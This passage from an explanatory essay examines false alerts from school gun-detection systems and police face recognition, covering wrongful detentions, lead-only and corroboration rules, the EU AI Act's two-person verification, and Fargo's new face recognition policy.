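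A further look at the school's cameras corrected the mistake, and the dispatcher told the officers on their way that the suspected weapon was probably an instrument. Kenwood's reviewers caught the error sooner, but the police who reached Allen do not seem to have heard from them.

Reviewers have good reason to forward doubtful gun alerts to the police. When a reviewer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that an object is a gun, calling the police is the better choice if failing to respond to a real gun would do more than 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary response. For a school shooting, it plausibly would. A careful reviewer who follows this rule will send police to many harmless objects. The harm from those visits depends on what the police believe when they arrive, so the reviewer should also tell them she is unsure, for example by reporting "possible gun, image unclear, checking other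 cameras" rather than "person with a weapon".

ZeroEyes and Omnilert both send a picture with the alert, so a reviewer can check it quickly. If a vision-language model instead summarised an hour of security video in text, the reviewer would first have to find the moment that a claim referred to, and would have no obvious way to notice a gun that the summary left out.

### Live face recognition

With live face recognition, cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and officers can stop anyone the software flags. Unlike the detectives in the Lipps case, these officers have the person in front of them and can get evidence from outside the picture by asking for a name or an identity document. Someone falsely matched may therefore lose a few minutes instead of several months. It is still a police stop, though, and it ends quickly only if the officer believes the answer.

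Ojo's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* reports that police at a St Petersburg railway station detained Dmitry Galyanskikh, the singer of a Russian rock band, after software identified him as the Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Gordon. A Russian court had sentenced Gordon in his absence to 14 years in prison. One officer checked Galyanskikh's stubble and hair for signs of a disguise, evidently trying to explain how he could be Gordon despite looking different. Police eventually released Galyanskikh.

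Wilding and Booth report that Thames Valley Police in England had scanned about 100,000 faces since December 2025, leading to six arrests, or about one for every 17,000 faces. If the software wrongly flagged one face in 10,000, it would have produced ten false alerts, more than the number of arrests. Officers might have resolved all ten with a question or two, but those alerts would not appear in arrest totals. A British border trial on the ferry route between Dublin and Holyhead compared thousands of passengers with a watchlist of 6,535 people and, according to Ojo, produced no matches, so officers had no alerts to check.

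### Rules that require a check

Police forces commonly treat a face match as a lead, which is a reason to investigate someone but not to arrest them. Guidance from the College of Policing in England says the same. Jacksonville Beach already had such a rule when its officer sought the warrant that led to Dillon's arrest. Florence also had one when its police arrested Osorio, according to his complaint.

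One problem with a lead-only rule is that it requires something more than the match without defining it. The Jacksonville Beach order required the agency to make its "own identity determination", and Dillon's lawyers argue that an officer could reasonably think a line-up met this requirement. Thames Valley Police likewise cite their officers' visual assessment. In both cases, the extra step was another comparison of appearance, influenced by the same search. A stronger rule would require evidence that could reveal whether the software had picked a look-alike, such as phone location data, bank records or proof of where the person was that day.

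Detroit and Indiana have closed one of these gaps. Detroit police may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up, under the settlement of a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom they wrongly arrested in 2020. Indiana has a similar law. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the 14 arrests on their list to contaminated line-ups. A rule like this would probably have stopped the warrant for Dillon, since the investigator had little other evidence. Taken literally, it would not cover Kimberlee Williams or Choudhury, because officers confirmed the matches in their cases by comparing photographs.

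In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Osorio's lawsuit against the detective to proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", ID Tech reports. The detective is accused of relying solely on the match, so the judge did not have to decide whether a look-alike line-up counts as corroboration.

From December 2027, Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act will require two people to separately verify a remote biometric identification. The law can exempt police and border authorities, so the rule may not apply where a mistake can lead to an arrest. The article does not apply in the United States or Britain, and it does not cover gun detection, because gun detection does not identify anyone.

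The cases suggest that a second reviewer would help much only if the two judgements were separate. Detectives in three Maryland counties all accepted the match to Kimberlee Williams. Suppose each reviewer accepts a convincing look-alike half the time. If their errors were independent, both would accept the look-alike 25 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.7, about what Steyvers and colleagues estimated for two people classifying noisy photographs, that would rise to about 43 percent. Two reviewers would still be better than one, but one reviewer who checked the suspect's alibi might do better than either pair.

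Fargo's new policy goes further than a lead-only rule. Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), issued the day after Zibolski admitted errors in the Lipps case, requires a supervisor's approval before a search. It tells officers to submit all the images they have of the suspect and bans them from using other police departments' software. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, the investigator and a supervisor must make sure independent evidence supports it. Officers must also record how many leads the search produced and what else they did to confirm the person's identity.

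These rules would have blocked the West Fargo search in the Lipps case, or at least made someone ask which photographs it had used. The requirement for independent evidence might have led a supervisor to ask whether Lipps had been in North Dakota. The policy is less clear about a name that an outside organization sends without being asked, as a bank did with Kimberlee Williams's. An officer who receives such a name may not know that a search took place, and so could not document it.

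The policy also requires a monthly review of how the department used face recognition and how each case ended. If Fargo published those reviews, they would include the leads that officers investigated and dropped, which almost never appear in lawsuits or news reports.
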